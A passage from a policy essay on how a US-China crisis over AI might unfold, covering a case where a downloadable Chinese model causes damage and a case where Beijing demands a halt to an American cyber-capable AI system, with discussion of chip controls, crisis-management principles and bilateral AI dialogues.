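In this version, Washington would probably assign blame first, as it did over the Chinese balloon in 2023. Beijing would again want Americans to accept that it was an accident. Which side raises blame first therefore depends partly on whose systems the model has damaged.

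Some differences would remain. Washington would probably ask for a call even while accusing Beijing, as it did then. Chinese leaders would need to agree on a position before replying, which could delay the technical explanation that would help China most. Company managers might also hide the failure from officials, and officials might hesitate to pass bad news to their superiors.

An apology from the company would probably carry less weight too, since many American officials doubt that large Chinese companies are independent of the state. Beijing could point out that anyone can download Kimi K3, so the operator might not be in China. This would sound like an excuse to Washington unless Beijing also helped find the operator.

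### Case two: one government demands a halt

Suppose Chinese intelligence reports that an American company is months away from an AI system that can break into almost any military network. Chinese leaders fear that it could disable command of their nuclear forces, and demand that Washington stop the work. According to the Quincy Institute's manual, Beijing would be extremely sensitive to any action that seemed to threaten its nuclear deterrent, such as an attack on command and communications. In this case, nobody has attacked anything, and the system may not work.

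The fear would have some basis. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that security concerns about Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had given only a limited release, were reason enough for the two governments to begin talks. American officials worry about a future Chinese equivalent. Chinese crisis specialists also list imbalances in new military capabilities among the causes of crises, and Johnston reports that cyber weapons are one of their examples.

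The table shows how the first five days might go.

| Day | Move | What the sender means | How the other side may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beijing privately warns that it cannot accept the system | There is still time to settle this quietly | Beijing wants concessions on computer chips |
| 2 | Washington replies that the company's research is lawful, and offers talks on AI safety | The work is no threat to China | Washington is delaying until the system is ready |
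| 3 | Beijing publicly demands a halt within a month | This is a serious warning | Beijing is bluffing, since its forces have not moved |
| 4 | Chinese hackers enter the company's network | Leaders need to know how far the work has got | China is preparing to sabotage it |
| 5 | The US military starts protecting the company's computers | The United States is defending itself | The system is a weapon after all |

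The misreading on the third day resembles the one in 1950, when American leaders dismissed a Chinese warning about Korea. But in 1950 Beijing was massing troops near Korea, and a dispute over an AI model has no border where it could do the same. To make its warning credible, Beijing might have to move forces somewhere else, most likely around Taiwan. The two governments would then face a Taiwan crisis as well, which would create far more ways for a war to start.

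The fourth day is dangerous because the same break-in could serve to inspect, steal or destroy the system. As the simulations suggested, Chinese leaders might not realise how threatening the break-in looked. Officers trained on the PLA's list of signals might regard even sabotage as a way to send a message.

In 2001 both governments could let a few days pass while diplomats looked for the right words. In this crisis the company's work would continue during the talks, so Chinese leaders who believed the report would see each day of negotiation as a gain for the United States. Washington could make waiting seem less dangerous with a short pause in the work, but American officials might think a pause would reward a threat.

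#### What the research covers

The manual discusses AI mainly as a tool leaders might use to make decisions in a crisis. AI could help them process more information, find patterns and avoid some human errors. It could also give them false confidence in its assessments, favour threats over de-escalation and push aside political judgement. It may leave leaders less time to decide.

These remarks are relevant to the first day of case two, when analysts might use AI to estimate what the American company can do. A confident but wrong estimate could start the crisis. But the manual does not examine a crisis *over* AI, and none of the simulations it describes began with one, so its findings on ships and aircraft are only indirect evidence about how leaders would behave in such a crisis.

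A Brookings study models in four phases how military AI could make a crisis worse. A government's response to an initial incident can involve more AI-enabled weapons, each of which can fail or provoke a further response. The study suggests that governments first agree on criteria for choosing which triggers and responses most need rules, such as how likely each is and how much harm it could do. This helps with drones and other weapons that governments already operate, but it does not address how to respond to a laboratory that has not yet finished its system.

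### How a demand for prevention brings in chip controls

A Chinese demand to stop one AI system would probably grow into a dispute over American technology policy. Chinese officials usually want to address the policies they think cause crises, and Washington restricts China's access to the advanced chips needed to train AI models. Beijing could argue that the United States is racing towards a decisive weapon while preventing China from defending itself.

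Many Chinese already believe that Washington is trying to hold back their country's development, according to the Quincy Institute's manual. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese state media have accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade, and that past talks on AI turned into exchanges of grievances. If Beijing brought up chip controls in a crisis, American officials might therefore conclude that it was trying to avoid discussing the danger.

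American officials would also see a contradiction in Beijing considering advanced AI so dangerous while wanting the chips to build it. Beijing would see no contradiction, because it believes the danger comes from only one side having the technology. The two governments could argue about this for weeks even if both were sincere.

The dispute would also arise if Washington made the demand. If American intelligence reported that a Chinese company was close to the same capability, Washington could tighten the chip controls and see this as a peaceful alternative to military pressure. Chinese leaders could see it as an attempt to keep their country permanently weaker, and restrict exports that American industry needs in response. They might also speed up the project, since they would expect to have fewer chips later.

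Swaine's proposed two-tier dialogue might help to separate these questions. The upper tier would discuss broad strategy and policy, including chip controls, while the lower tier would try to control the immediate crisis. Some officials would attend both. Beijing would agree only if it believed the upper tier could lead to real changes, because otherwise it would have little reason to let the lower tier solve Washington's immediate problem.

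### What could each side accept?

If Beijing demanded that an American company stop its research indefinitely, Washington would be very unlikely to order it. Washington could more easily limit its own use of the finished system. For example, it might promise not to use AI to attack nuclear command networks, or it might delay giving the system to the military while talks continue. It would want China to accept the same limits.

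Beijing could accept a temporary limit if it applied to both countries, but not one that made an American lead permanent. It would probably ask Washington not to introduce new chip controls during the talks. American officials might agree for a few weeks, though they would worry that China was using the time to catch up. The Chinese players proposed a ground rule that neither side should gain at the other's expense, but the two governments would disagree about whether it protected the existing American lead or required Washington to reduce it.

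A wider agreement to slow AI development together is harder to imagine, though it has some support in the United States. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges the two governments to discuss the idea, and to start by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research. Anthropic supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". Verification is the main difficulty in case two, because satellites can photograph a data centre and perhaps show how much power it uses, but they cannot show which model it is training.

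### Which of the eight principles survive?

The eight principles come from crises over visible things such as missiles, ships and islands. In case two, the threat is a secret AI system owned by a company, and the other government cannot easily tell whether work on it has stopped.

| Principle | In case two |
|---|---|
| Communicate clearly and be specific | Still useful, but a specific demand may reveal how Beijing got its information |
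| Pursue limited goals | Works if Beijing objects to a particular use, and fails if it demands an end to advanced AI research |
| Respond in proportion | Unclear, since there is no obvious equivalent to training a model |
| Avoid ideology and moralising | Survives, and costs neither side anything in security |
| Exercise restraint | In doubt if leaders believe that waiting means permanent defeat |
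| Issue no ultimatums | Survives, and matters more than before |
| Divide large disputes | Works for timing and military use, less well for the capability itself |
| Think about unintended consequences | Survives, because a threat may drive the project further into secrecy |

The rule against ultimatums matters more in an AI crisis because an opponent can't easily show that it has complied. In 1962 Kennedy could see whether Soviet ships turned back. If Washington shut down the AI project in case two, Beijing might suspect that the company had copied the model to another data centre. An ultimatum could then expire even though Washington had done what Beijing asked. A demand for something visible, such as a public order keeping the system out of military networks, would be safer.

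Company ownership of AI systems makes this worse. The president may not know exactly what a company has built, and an executive hoping to attract investors may exaggerate what it can do. A reassurance from the White House will do little to convince Chinese officials if they think the company is hiding something or that the government secretly runs it. The company would probably have to give its own government more information before either government could reassure the other.

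Dividing a dispute over AI into separate issues is harder than it was in 2001, when the aircrew, the aircraft and the surveillance flights were separate matters. The same AI model may write software, help to design medicines and break into networks, and Washington cannot hand over or ban only its ability to break into networks. The dispute can still be partly divided, because Washington can decide separately who may use the model, for what purpose and when.

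Restraint is the hardest of these expectations to defend. If an AI system would give one country lasting military superiority, a rival that waited would lose its last chance to prevent that. Anyone who accepts that assumption has a serious argument for acting early, perhaps by sabotage.

But the assumption would be very difficult to confirm. The model might perform well in a test and fail against a defended military network. The other country might soon build its own or find ways to protect itself. Sabotage might destroy only one of several copies and give the victim a reason to retaliate. Since a mistaken attack could start a war between nuclear powers, leaders should require much better evidence than they would need for a diplomatic protest. Uncertain leaders should therefore still show restraint, and in case two leaders would nearly always be uncertain, but this rule gives much less guidance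 to those who have convinced themselves that the assumption is true.

### Is AI a core interest?

The gap between American and Chinese ideas of crisis would probably matter less over AI than over Taiwan. A government can limit how it uses a model, or postpone a test, without giving up territory. It can also keep such a concession private more easily, so leaders have less to fear from nationalist anger.

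Specialists in both countries also fear accidents. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe travelling to China before the May summit to discuss the risk that people could lose control of AI. American experts often tell their Chinese counterparts that a catastrophe would cross borders even if it began in the United States, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. The presidents are further apart. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi says that people must keep control of it (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

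Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that the two governments can sustain a dialogue if it meets regularly, keeps to a narrow subject and is useful to both. Their model is the military maritime talks, which Beijing suspended in 2022 but later resumed.

However, a shared fear of accidents helps much more in case one, where both governments want to know why an AI system failed, than in case two, where China fears that the system will work.

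The gap could therefore matter more if either government decided that AI was vital. The PLA specialist Yu Qiaohua includes long-term national development in his list of core interests, so Beijing could treat tighter chip controls as a threat to a core interest. On Wang Yong's view, the eight principles would then no longer apply.

Yu's list is not government policy. Beijing also kept talking about AI in November 2026 despite new chip controls, which suggests it still considers the subject negotiable.

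Washington could make the same mistake of treating too much as vital. If a president believed that American security depended on staying ahead in AI, even a short pause would look like a dangerous loss. Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, expected the race for leadership in military, intelligence and commercial AI to intensify, and he thought this made talks between the governments essential. His position shows that an American official can want to win the race and still discuss its risks with China.

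The two governments may also measure losses from different starting points. American leaders could see any narrowing of their lead as a loss, while Chinese leaders could feel the same about anything that kept China from catching up. Both would then be more willing to take risks, as prospect theory predicts.

Case two could become dangerous even if Beijing never declared AI itself a core interest. If Chinese leaders believed that an American system could disable their nuclear forces or decide a war over Taiwan, they would already have a core interest to defend. American officials who thought they were discussing one company's research might not realise this until Chinese forces began to move.
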